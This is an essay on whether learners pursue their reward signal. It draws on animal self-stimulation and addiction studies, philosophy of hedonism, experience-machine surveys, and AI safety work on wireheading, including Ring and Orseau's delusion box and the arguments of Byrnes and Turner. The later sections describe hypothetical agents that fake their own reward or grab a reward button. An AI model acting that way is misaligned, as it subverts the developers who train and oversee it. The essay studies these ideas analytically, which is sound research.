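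Rats choose company over drugs even more readily than they choose sweet water over drugs. In a 2018 study, Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a short visit from another rat. The rats nearly always chose the visit, including those that had shown signs of addiction. Venniro's team got a similar result with cocaine in 2021. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose company every time, except when the visit came after a long delay or brought a punishment. *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine* (Zernig, Kummer and Prast, 2013) describes a milder effect, in which four 15-minute meetings were enough for rats to prefer a compartment where they had met another rat to one where they had received cocaine.

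A rat that prefers a companion to heroin is choosing a target in the world over a drug, but it isn't giving up its reward signal. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reports that artificially activating the neurons that respond when a rat meets young rats is enough to produce self-stimulation. A preference for sweet water over cocaine is better evidence that a rat can forgo reward signal. Lenoir and colleagues pooled measurements from earlier studies and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sugar or saccharin did, so their rats apparently chose the option with less dopamine. This is not conclusive, because receptors may adapt to large amounts of dopamine, and the neurons that receive it may then respond less than the dopamine level suggests.

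A minority of animals do seem to become addicted. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues gave rats cocaine for about three months and looked for three signs of addiction: trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, working very hard for a dose, and continuing even when they also received a shock. About 17 percent of the rats showed all three signs, which is close to the share of human cocaine users who become dependent. This may be a coincidence, since the researchers had to choose the cutoff for each sign.

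### Pressing a lever for light

Optogenetics, the technique that Steinberg's team used to undo blocking, lets an animal stimulate its own brain as Olds's rats did, but it can target dopamine neurons alone. In 2009 Hsing-Chen Tsai and colleagues stimulated these neurons while mice were in one of two chambers. The mice later spent more time in that chamber if the stimulation had come in fast bursts, but not if it had come in slow, regular pulses. In 2011 Ilana Witten and colleagues showed that rats would poke their noses into a hole thousands of times for bursts of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats poked less when the researchers also delivered the light without a poke, so they were sensitive to whether poking made a difference.

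Like current in the hypothalamus, this stimulation doesn't sate an animal as food does. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever for it, and their pressing didn't decline with satiation. They also pressed faster when each dose required more presses, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady. An animal that wanted as much signal as possible would have no reason to keep that rate steady unless it was already pressing as fast as it could. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice quickly stopped pressing when the laser stopped working, so the pressing was not simply a fixed habit.

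Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested how much punishment mice would accept to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. The mice pressed a lever to turn on a laser that made dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts. The laser started five seconds after the final press, to imitate the delay of an injected drug, and a mouse could earn at most 80 stimulations a day. After 12 days, every third stimulation came with a mild shock to the feet, which a cue signaled in advance. The shock was strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water.

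| Reward | Mice that kept taking it despite shocks |
|---|---|
| Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Intravenous cocaine | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Sugar water | 0 of 13 |

The mice that persisted cut their intake by less than a fifth, while nearly all the others cut theirs by more than four fifths. Before the shocks began, the two groups had pressed at the same rate and worked about equally hard for a single stimulation. In a separate set of mice, those that persisted were no less sensitive to pain than the others. The only early sign of which mice would persist was that they had learned to press the lever repeatedly while waiting for the laser, though these presses had no effect.

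Of the animal results, this one is the most alarming for anyone who relies on the human counter-example. The share of mice that persisted was about three times as high with direct stimulation as with cocaine, which suggests that ordinary drugs understate the effect of direct access to the signal. But the mice had nothing else to do in the box. The share also changed when Vincent Pascoli's group later repeated the test with a slightly stronger shock, and 52 of 124 mice, or 42 percent, persisted. A different team found the same split between persistent and cautious mice in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026).

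Cocaine and laser stimulation of dopamine neurons partly substitute for each other. Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever for the stimulation. When they injected the mice with cocaine just before a session, the number of stimulations the mice took in 45 minutes fell from about 85 to about 30 at the highest dose. A mouse that wanted the lever itself should have kept pressing. Perhaps the cocaine had already produced the state that the mice were pressing for. If so, the result would be some of the best evidence that an animal can pursue an effect of dopamine and not just the object that delivers it. But cocaine might also have made the laser less effective or the mice too restless to press, and the experiment didn't include a control for these possibilities.

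Persistence seems to depend on more than dopamine. The mice that kept pressing had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps animals evaluate options. When the team quietened these neurons with a drug, 5 of 16 mice persisted, compared with 14 of the same 16 without it. The drug sessions always came first, so some of the difference may be due to practice. *The transition to compulsion in addiction* contrasts this result with evidence from people and other animals that addiction involves habit and a loss of control by the front of the brain. If habit is the better description, an addicted person who takes a drug is not acting on a desire for the signal or anything else.

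### Laser or fat

In 2026 the same group published *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues). They let mice that weren't hungry choose between a drop of a fat solution, which mice find very tasty, and either laser stimulation or cocaine. The stimulation was either short (two bursts) or long (thirty bursts).

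| Alternative to fat | Mice tested | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation | 68 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Long stimulation | 27 | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| Long stimulation with a risk of shock | 27 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Low dose of cocaine | 25 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| High dose of cocaine | 49 | 45% | 0% | 55% |

The strength of the signal mattered a great deal. Most mice were indifferent to a short stimulation, but more than three quarters preferred the long one to food. In another group that had strongly preferred direct stimulation, two thirds went back to the fat instead when stimulation carried the risk of a shock.

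Pascoli and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during the task. Once the mice knew what to expect, fat produced hardly any extra dopamine on delivery, whereas the laser still produced a surge every time. Yet 40 percent of the mice chose fat over the short stimulation, which they would not have done if mice simply preferred whatever delivered the most dopamine. The rise in dopamine at the cue for each reward, before the reward arrived, predicted a mouse's choice, but the size of the surge did not. A mouse whose dopamine rose more at the cue for fat tended to choose fat.

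These mice therefore seem to choose by learned value rather than by the amount of signal they are about to receive. This counts against step 3 of the argument, because the surge from the laser fitted reinforcement as well as anything could. The mice were also nearly identical genetically, so something other than genes must explain why one mouse came to value the laser and another the fat. The researchers suggest changes in how genes are switched on and off, but they did not test this.

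### An error that learning cannot cancel

Why would a drug ever become more attractive than everything else? David Redish's model of addiction, published in 2004, gives a precise answer. Redish proposed that a drug such as cocaine adds an error D directly, through its effect on dopamine, and that no expectation can cancel it. Leaving out later rewards, the error on each dose is:

δ = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

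Suppose the drug's ordinary reward is 1, D is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first dose gives an error of 1.1 and raises the value to 0.22. The value passes 1 on the eleventh dose. From then on the first expression is smaller than D, so the error stays at 0.1 and each dose adds 0.02 to the value, without limit.

| Doses | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
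| 5 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 20.79 |

If D were just a little extra reward, the value would stop at 1.1, but it keeps growing because the error can never fall below D. A friendship worth 5 would outweigh the drug until the 211th dose. Reaching that dose takes about four years at one dose a week, and a little over one day at 200 puffs a day. So the model explains why repetition matters. It also explains how a learner could end up acting as if it wanted nothing but its reward signal while having no interest in that signal, since all the value goes to the drug, the lever or the cigarette.

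Taken literally, though, it predicts that everyone who keeps using a drug will eventually become addicted. Many people drink a glass of wine with dinner for fifty years without becoming addicted. The rats that chose sweet water over cocaine had also taken hundreds of doses over the previous 18 days.

If cocaine always leaves a positive error, as the model holds, a cue that already predicts cocaine should not stop a rat from learning about a new one. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues trained rats with one cue for cocaine, then added a second, and found that the first blocked learning about the second, as a cue for food would. So cocaine, at least in that experiment, behaved like a reward that rats can learn to expect.

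Laser stimulation fits the model better than cocaine does. In the experiment by Usypchuk and colleagues, rats that already expected both food and a laser pulse still learned about a new cue, as Redish's D would predict. Pascoli and colleagues point out the same contrast between cocaine and the laser, but their own mice did not fit the other half of the model. They gave 29 mice more than 500 further trials with short stimulation and fat over a month. The dopamine response to the laser's cue did not grow, and the mice did not come to prefer the laser. If anything, those without a preference moved slightly towards fat.

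The laser may still leave an error, because dopamine surged at every stimulation. Dopamine also dipped when the researchers left out an expected stimulation, which shows that the mice had learned to expect it, but Redish's model predicts this dip too, because D appears only when the drug does. The surge probably persists while something else limits how much value a cue can acquire. The model could include such a limit, but then it would no longer explain why a drug should come to be valued more than every natural reward.

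Peter Shizgal, who has spent decades measuring how hard rats will work for brain stimulation, has raised further doubts. In 2020 he, Ivan Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues let rats work for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons while varying its strength and the time needed to earn it. The rats spent nearly all their time working for stimulation that was strong and quick to earn, and much less when it was weak or slow to earn. If each stimulation added value without limit, even a weak one should eventually be worth almost any amount of work. The team also tested a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer. It changed the rats' willingness to work for the laser in a different way from their willingness to work for electrical current in the medial forebrain bundle. They concluded that the current can reward a rat partly through neurons that bypass the dopamine system. Dopamine would then be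 only one of several signals that an animal will work for.

### Why most people abstain

Most adults don't use heroin or cocaine, and people often cite this as evidence that humans don't pursue their reward signal. The strength of this evidence depends on why people abstain, and there are at least three reasons.

Many people have never tried the drug, so their abstinence is weak evidence of how it would affect them. Abstinence may also depend more on price and opportunity than on character. Almost half of the soldiers in Robins's survey used heroin or opium when heroin was cheap and easy to get.

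Most people who do try cocaine never become dependent on it, and most of Lenoir's rats sampled cocaine every day and still chose the sweet water. This is much better support for the human counter-example, because these learners have tried the drug and still prefer something else. But the preference holds for particular doses and alternatives. Mice strongly preferred the long stimulation to fat, and nobody knows what the human equivalent would be. If a device gave people a stronger and faster signal than any drug does, a much smaller share might prefer something else.

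A person may also refuse a drug because she foresees that it would change what she wants. She may expect heroin to feel wonderful but turn it down because she thinks she would care less about her children afterwards. She is judging her future desires by her present ones, and so she protects her attachment to her children. This requires understanding how a drug changes the person who takes it, which rats presumably don't, so foresight can't explain why rats prefer sweet water. It can't fully explain the veterans' behavior either, since about half of those who had been addicted used heroin again at home.

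It is hard to tell how common this kind of refusal is, because people also turn drugs down for fear of an overdose, arrest or their family's disapproval. One could ask them to imagine a drug that felt exactly like heroin but was safe and legal and left their desires unchanged. People who would take that drug but refuse real heroin have a weak reward drive and are guarding against capture, while those who would refuse even the harmless version have little interest in the feeling. An imagined offer is weaker evidence than a real one, because people don't always predict their own choices well.

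Foreseeing addiction helps people most before their first dose. Smokers know that cigarettes are addictive, and many try to quit several times. By the time Portenoy's patient asked her family for help with the stimulator, she couldn't stick to her decision for long.

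## Whether people pursue reward after all: from Butler to 2026

A woman who turns down heroin because it might make her care less about her children seems to want something besides a good feeling. Psychological hedonists disagree, holding that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else as a means to those. They would say she refuses the drug because she expects guilt and loneliness to outweigh the high, and looks after her children because their company makes her feel good.

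If psychological hedonism is true and "reward" means felt pleasure, humans are not a counter-example. People who seek food and friends would be seeking reward, having learned that both are good sources of it. The theory is hard to refute with examples of generosity. When a man gives his savings to a stranger, a hedonist can reply that the man wanted the warm glow of giving, or wanted to avoid the shame of walking past.

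### Butler's reply

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, answered the hedonists of his day in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that much of our pleasure comes from getting things we already want. Suppose a woman is delighted when her town's football team wins, while her neighbour, who doesn't care about the result, watches the same match and feels nothing. The win pleases her only because she wanted it, so her desire for the win can't simply be a desire for the pleasure it brings.

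The argument works well for football and friendship. News that a friend has recovered from an illness gives little pleasure to someone who didn't care about the friend. The argument works less well for rice pudding. The woman expected little from her first pudding, enjoyed it because it was sweet, and only then wanted another. Butler could point out that she was hungry, but people also enjoy a chocolate someone hands them after a large lunch.

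A hedonist can also ask how she came to care about the team. Perhaps her father took her to matches as a child and she loved those Saturdays. In that case pleasure produced the desire, but it doesn't follow that she now wants pleasure. Still, after twenty seasons she may go mainly for the thrill, whatever she wanted at first. Butler's argument shows that some desires have objects other than pleasure, but not how many do. Other desires can still aim at pleasure, as when someone gets into a hot bath after a cold day just for the feeling.

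### Nozick's machine

If people want friends only for the pleasure, they should accept the same pleasure from an easier source. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience she likes. She would think she was making a friend or writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. In a later version, she enters for life and forgets that she did. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in.

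Nozick's target was the theory that only pleasure is good for us, a claim about well-being, not motivation. But refusals also count against psychological hedonism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, because people who refuse are choosing the less pleasant life. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original offer to 79 first-year students, and 84 percent preferred reality.

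Many of the people who refused had reasons that Nozick had tried to rule out. About a third of them rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too. A hedonist can add that the thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant now, and that people put off the dentist for the same kind of reason. This probably explains some refusals. To explain all of them, hedonists have to assume an unconscious desire for pleasure that overrides what people knowingly choose, and they have little independent evidence that such a desire exists.

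### Already in the machine

Someone who refuses Nozick's offer keeps both their current life and their contact with reality, so the refusal doesn't show which of the two they want. Even someone who doesn't care about reality at all could refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for the current state of affairs.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, separated them by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine being told by a stranger at the door that, by mistake, their whole life so far had been a computer program running in an experience machine, and asked whether they would like to unplug. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. In the first, they were told nothing about their real life outside. In the second, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and in the third, multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According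 to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent wanted to unplug in the first version, 13 percent in the prison version and 50 percent in the Monaco version. The encyclopedia gives 13 percent for the reversed scenario in general, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

In another version, De Brigard told participants that life outside the machine was nothing like the life they had experienced so far, and 59 percent chose to stay in it. He concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they know, whether real or virtual. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he suggests risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing Nozick's machine.

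Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed offer has the opposite flaw. The machine is now the status quo, so the bias works in its favour. Together, the two results still put rough limits on the size of the effect. If the same people had answered both questions, with 84 percent choosing reality in the first and 54 percent in the second, between 38 and 54 percent would have chosen reality both times, and at least 30 percent would have changed sides. This is only an illustration, because the students and the scenarios differed. The 54 percent also comes from a group of 24 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

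The Monaco result is awkward for psychological hedonists, because half of the students stayed in an ordinary simulated life when they could have been rich artists by the sea. Some may still have been choosing what they thought would be more pleasant, because they doubted that money would make them happier for long or expected to miss everyone they knew. But a preference for the life one already has is not a desire for pleasure, even if it is irrational, and it may be rational if people want to keep their friends and their plans. De Brigard's study therefore weakens the claim that people value reality for its own sake, but gives little support to the claim that they want only pleasure.

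Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students to choose for Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Of these students, 55 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's original scenario. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points of the roughly 40-point rise to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. The status quo therefore explained less than a third of the rise, although the split might have been different if he had made the changes in another order.

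Boris's machine life was also far more enjoyable, so people who value both reality and pleasure could reasonably have chosen it for him. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for Boris. The encyclopedia calls the study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness by living in reality in this version, so even a slight suspicion about the machine could lead people to choose reality. The result is evidence against complete indifference to reality, but it can't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

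### Friends, family and a pill

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's study in 2011, partly because leaving the machine might also mean losing every existing relationship. Weijers took up this point in 2018. He asked 140 American adults whether permanently entering a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others. He gave another 101 people the same offer, but told them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and that the new machine would simulate being with improved versions of these people.

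In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the method of delivery instead, comparing a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill" that changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Offer | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Machine no happier than reality, for a stranger (Rowland) | 10% |
| Nozick's original machine (Weijers) | 16% |
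| Short version of Nozick's machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| More enjoyable machine (Weijers) | 42% |
| Experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| More enjoyable machine, family and friends already in theirs (Weijers) | 68% |

The wording and samples vary between studies, so only comparisons within a study are safe. In both such comparisons, more people accept artificial pleasure when they have to give up less of what they already have. The encyclopedia considers the pill a different thought experiment, because it no longer makes people choose between reality and pleasure. But the pill is the better test of whether people pursue reward, because someone who takes it keeps her friends and gets more of the feeling.

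Tomasik (2014) explains the refusals with a weighted sum. A person's own happiness counts for 1 in her decisions, each of her two children's and her brother's for 0.5, her spouse's for 0.3 and her best friend's for 0.1. The weights are only illustrative. Suppose the machine would add 10 to her happiness and her absence would take 6 from each of the other five. The total change is 10 − 1.9 × 6, or −1.4, so she refuses. If the others have all entered machines already, her absence takes nothing from them, the total is +10, and she accepts. Her reward drive is weak in both cases, and her decision changes only because her absence no longer affects the others.

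The 32 percent who still refused after their family and friends had gone don't fit this sum. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to enter the first machine, which would make sense if they had less to lose. He tested many such traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this result may be due to chance.

All these answers are about imaginary offers. Smith thinks survey respondents can't put themselves in the position of someone who really has to choose. The reply in the encyclopedia is that their detachment makes them more rational. That may help a philosopher who wants to know what is good for us, but it doesn't help predict what people would do once a real signal had begun to change them.

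### Wanted because of the signal

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism against Nozick in 2000 by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to plug in. This defence is risky even if he is right about how desires form, because a desire shaped by pleasure can still be a desire for a friend, as people who cite the human counter-example believe. Several accounts of motivation develop this idea, and each has implications for a person offered the signal alone.

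Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward theory of desire in 2004. On his theory, to want a friend's company for its own sake is to have a brain that treats the company as a reward, so that perceiving or thinking of it as happening contributes to a learning signal. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* defends a theory of this kind and argues that this link to learning is more fundamental to desire than tendencies to act or feel in certain ways. On this view, the rewards are things like a friend's company, so an electrode that triggers the learning signal without the company gives someone who wants company nothing she wanted. She should refuse it unless her brain also treats the feeling it produces as a reward.

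The theory has to explain why she still wants visits that she fully expects, even though dopamine neurons hardly respond to expected rewards. It can if desire depends on the reward r in the formula for prediction error, and not on the error itself. But r is much harder to find in a human brain than the error, so researchers can't easily check what a given person's brain counts as a reward.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from this difficulty, which they call the reward paradox. A video game gives a learning program its points directly, but nothing in nature hands out points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. They suggest that it compares the person's present state with a set of goals, or setpoints, and that reward is the progress she makes towards them:

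reward = old distance from the goals − new distance

Suppose the woman is 6 units short of her goal for food and 8 short of her goal for company. Her combined distance from the two goals is 10, the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with sides 6 and 8. A pudding that cuts the food gap by 3 reduces this distance to about 8.5, for a reward of 1.5. A chat that cuts the company gap by 3 reduces it to 7.8, for a reward of 2.2. If she has already eaten enough, the pudding takes her past her goal and the reward is negative.

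On this account, a person is trying to reach her goals and the reward only measures her progress, so a reward signal without progress has no appeal. A person who wanted the reward for its own sake would have odd incentives, such as to skip lunch so that dinner would close a bigger gap and bring more reward. People do sometimes work up an appetite, but few organise their lives around it. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days, which looks more like reaching a goal than maximising a reward.

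Their own experiment is weaker evidence for the theory. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the number of whichever animal was scarcer. They tended to even up the numbers, but anyone who wanted the money would do that. The brain scans are more helpful, since activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of how many animals the zoo held.

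Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know where goals come from. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. They also accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full. So their theory allows a person to accept the reward signal alone, for pleasure. In one version of the theory, a single goal, such as getting a drug, can come to dominate the others.

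At a symposium in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx proposed that reward signals are evidence about value. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but her judgement is about the tree, not her retina. Similarly, the reward signal from a pudding helps her estimate the pudding's "basic value", his term for the quantity her mind is trying to obtain. On this view, a manufactured signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and she can discount it once she knows its source.

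Suppose she eats an unfamiliar pudding and receives a signal of 10, but knows that a tablet she took earlier adds 8 to every signal. The pudding accounts for only 2. If its value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, she should raise the value to 1, whereas someone who didn't know about the tablet would raise it to 5. A rational person should refuse an offer of the signal alone, because she would only be deceiving herself about what is worth having.

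Many people who understand their drug well still crave it. An optical illusion may be a better analogy for this than de Font-Reaulx's slides suggest, because two lines can still look unequal after you measure them. Knowing where a craving comes from may change what a smoker believes about cigarettes, and even what he decides, without removing the craving. De Font-Reaulx's mathematics also assumes that the signal is right on average. If basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the learner's estimates never become accurate.

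The argument against accepting the signal has a deeper gap. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and leaves open what, if anything, has it. If feeling good has basic value, a pill that makes someone feel good delivers basic value, and there is nothing to discount. All three accounts are therefore compatible with a person wanting pleasure alongside other things, and none predicts how many people will accept the pill. De Font-Reaulx's account does make one prediction that doctors could test. If they told a randomly chosen half of their patients on dopamine agonists that the drug can make gambling more attractive, those patients should come to value gambling less than the others do.

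### Wanting pleasure and wanting dopamine

Hardly anyone would choose the less enjoyable of two otherwise identical dinners. If the reward is pleasure, that is enough for a weak reward drive. The human counter-example still supports a narrower claim, that a learner trained by reward can also keep wanting other things strongly enough to turn down a large amount of pleasure for them. The surveys support this claim for many people, but they asked only about imaginary offers.

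Wanting pleasure is also different from wanting dopamine activity, since the brain can produce wanting and liking separately. Suppose one tablet produced pleasure without changing dopamine activity, and another caused bursts of dopamine and a restless urge to take more, but no pleasure. Someone who understood the choice would probably see little reason to take the second, though no one has run this experiment.

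How much this distinction protects the counter-example depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a by-product that plays no part in learning, people who pursue it are not pursuing their training signal, and the counter-example is barely weakened. But pleasure may be how the brain's innate reward signal feels. In that case most people want their training signal to some degree, and they forgo more of it only when getting it would mean giving up something they want more.

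## 2011 to 2022: humans become evidence about artificial agents

Whether people ultimately want pleasure is an old and open question. The corresponding question about artificial agents hardly came up in much of the theory, because theorists defined a reinforcement-learning agent as one that maximises its reward. Between 2011 and 2022, a few AI safety researchers began to cite human behaviour, sometimes their own, as evidence against this assumption.

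### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined an agent that can alter its own observations. They modelled it on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected score. Each observation contains a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information, and passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box runs any program the agent chooses. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1.

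Whether the agent should do this depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box, it expects at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum in any world without a box. Programming the box is therefore certain to be better once:

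p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure if r̄ is 0.5, or 91 percent sure if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be that sure.

They rightly call the agent's choice trivial, because they define its score at each moment as the reward in its latest observation, and nothing else in the world counts. The agent learns by revising its beliefs about its environment, but no experience can change what it is trying to get. It starts at step 4 of the four-step argument. The result shows what a strong reward drive would lead to, but not whether training by reward produces one.

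The result also holds for some agents that don't seek reward. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose goal is a pattern in its observations, and it uses the box because the box can fake the pattern. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations uses the box to feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has no lasting reason to use the box. The problem therefore comes from defining an agent's goal in terms of its inputs, whether or not one of those inputs is a reward.

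Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment, since in both cases an action raises the agent's own reward. The analogy is less precise about why the rat and the agent act, because the rat has to receive the current before reinforcement can raise the value of the lever, whereas the agent only has to believe that the box exists.

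Hibbard then wrote that he himself doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He concluded that an agent can avoid wireheading if its goals refer to its model of the world and not to its inputs. His evidence is only his own introspection, and people also avoid methamphetamine for other reasons. But the same explanation became central to the debate nine years later.

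### A planner and the process that edits her desires

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, thinks that people learn within their lifetimes by model-based reinforcement learning, and that developers may build advanced AI that learns the same way. Such a learner builds a model of the world, including the rewards it can expect, and plans with it. It can't run its reward circuits on hypothetical cases, so someone who wonders whether she will enjoy a film a second time has to watch it again to find out.

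Byrnes divides such a learner into two parts. One is a planner that acts on its desires and starts with none. The other, which he calls a "demon", is a simple process that edits those desires. This process has access to the reward signal and to the planner's estimate of how well a situation satisfies its desires. If the planner rates a situation at 10 and the signal is −5, the prediction error is −15, and the process makes something less desirable to shrink the gap next time. The process doesn't understand the world, what produces the signal or what the desires mean, so it can only follow a rule of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment.

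After the woman's first rice pudding, for example, the process would have made the café more attractive to her. She would then plan lunches there without needing to think about reward at all.

Because of this division, "the learner maximises reward" can be true in one sense and false in another. Byrnes calls the planner and the editing process together a reward-maximising agent, since the edits keep shifting her desires towards whatever brings reward. The planner by herself just pursues her desires. The agent in the delusion box has no such division, because it measures success by the signal itself.

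The planner may eventually learn that she has a reward signal, and could then come to desire it. Byrnes offers three considerations that bear on whether she will:

- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to whatever was active slightly before the prediction error, the signal itself is a poor candidate, because it arrives too late.
- **The first predictor keeps the credit.** A child learns that candy predicts certain reward signals. Years later she learns that some pattern of activity in her brain predicts them too. This doesn't make her want the brain activity, because the candy already predicts the reward and leaves little error for the editing process to act on. Byrnes relates this to blocking, which only delays the transfer of credit if the older cue sometimes fails.
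- **Prior bias.** The process may favour some kinds of cue whatever their record. Byrnes suggests that the amygdala can base its predictions only on fairly simple patterns in what a person senses, while parts of the prefrontal cortex can also use abstract ideas.

A bias towards simple sensory cues would favour the taste of candy over an abstract idea such as "activity in my reward circuits". Byrnes says he is still confused about how this works, and the bias could also favour reward itself, since a feeling of pleasure may be as simple to sense as a taste. For an artificial agent that receives its reward as a number among its inputs, as Ring and Orseau's does, the reward may be the simplest cue.

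Byrnes accepts that people can also come to desire the signal itself. A person is sometimes thinking about the signal when something unexpectedly good happens, and the signal then gets some of the credit, along with food and friends. Byrnes therefore expects a mixture of desires, which is what he sees in people. If a drive for reward is roughly the desire to feel good, he thinks almost everyone has one, but it is almost always weak. He isn't sure of that premise, because pleasure has a complicated relationship with the signal that trains the brain.

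The absence of a strong drive is less reassuring than it sounds, because a strong drive means wanting nothing except the reward signal. Someone who would give up her job, friends and health for the signal, but who was still slightly fond of her cat, would have only a weak drive by this definition. Her behaviour depends on how strong the drive is relative to her other desires, which Byrnes's model doesn't predict. So he thinks a robot whose owner rewards it with a button on a remote control might or might not want to grab the remote, and he still considers such a button a bad idea.

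### Turner's pizza

In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, argued against the older assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His two main claims were that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that developers should think of reward as what changes the agent rather than as a statement of how good an outcome is.

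He imagines someone getting pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the expectation that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the shop is nearby, and the movement that brings the slice to the mouth. (In November 2022 he revised his wording, because reward can do more than strengthen computations that already exist.)

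Credit assignment can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the person has them. Someone who often thinks "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry" before a bite will increasingly act for the sake of reward, and Turner accepts that this could eventually lead to wireheading. But he sees no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. He asks why a robot learning to put away trash in a blue room would think "this will lead to reward" any more than "this will lead to the wall being blue".

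One answer is that the next room may be green, but reward is present whenever the robot learns something. Turner partly concedes this for agents that train on many different tasks, and in 2025 he conceded more about language models.

Turner's robot already wants the trash put away by the time it understands the button that delivers its reward. It foresees that pressing the button would reinforce pressing, until it neglected the trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, would avoid it because they don't want to stop caring about dogs.

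For example, suppose a day of tidying brings the robot 10 units of tidiness and 1 unit of signal, while a day of pressing the button brings 5 units of signal and no tidiness. The robot values each unit of tidiness at 1. At first it also values each unit of signal at 1, but after pressing the button for a while, it values each unit of signal at 4.

| | Value of a day spent tidying | Value of a day at the button |
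|---|---|---|
| Before it has ever pressed | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 |
| After a spell of pressing | 10 + 4 = 14 | 20 |

The robot refuses to press the button at first, but once it has pressed, it can't stop, even though the button itself hasn't changed. If it could press at night without neglecting its work or changing its values, it would get 16 a day and would press from the start. A robot that couldn't foresee that it would lose interest in tidying would also expect 16 a day, and would press by mistake. Turner therefore advises developers to keep the button away from an agent until it can predict what pressing would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

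Turner also replies to the argument that training favours whatever fits reward best. He says that if training selects for reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally.

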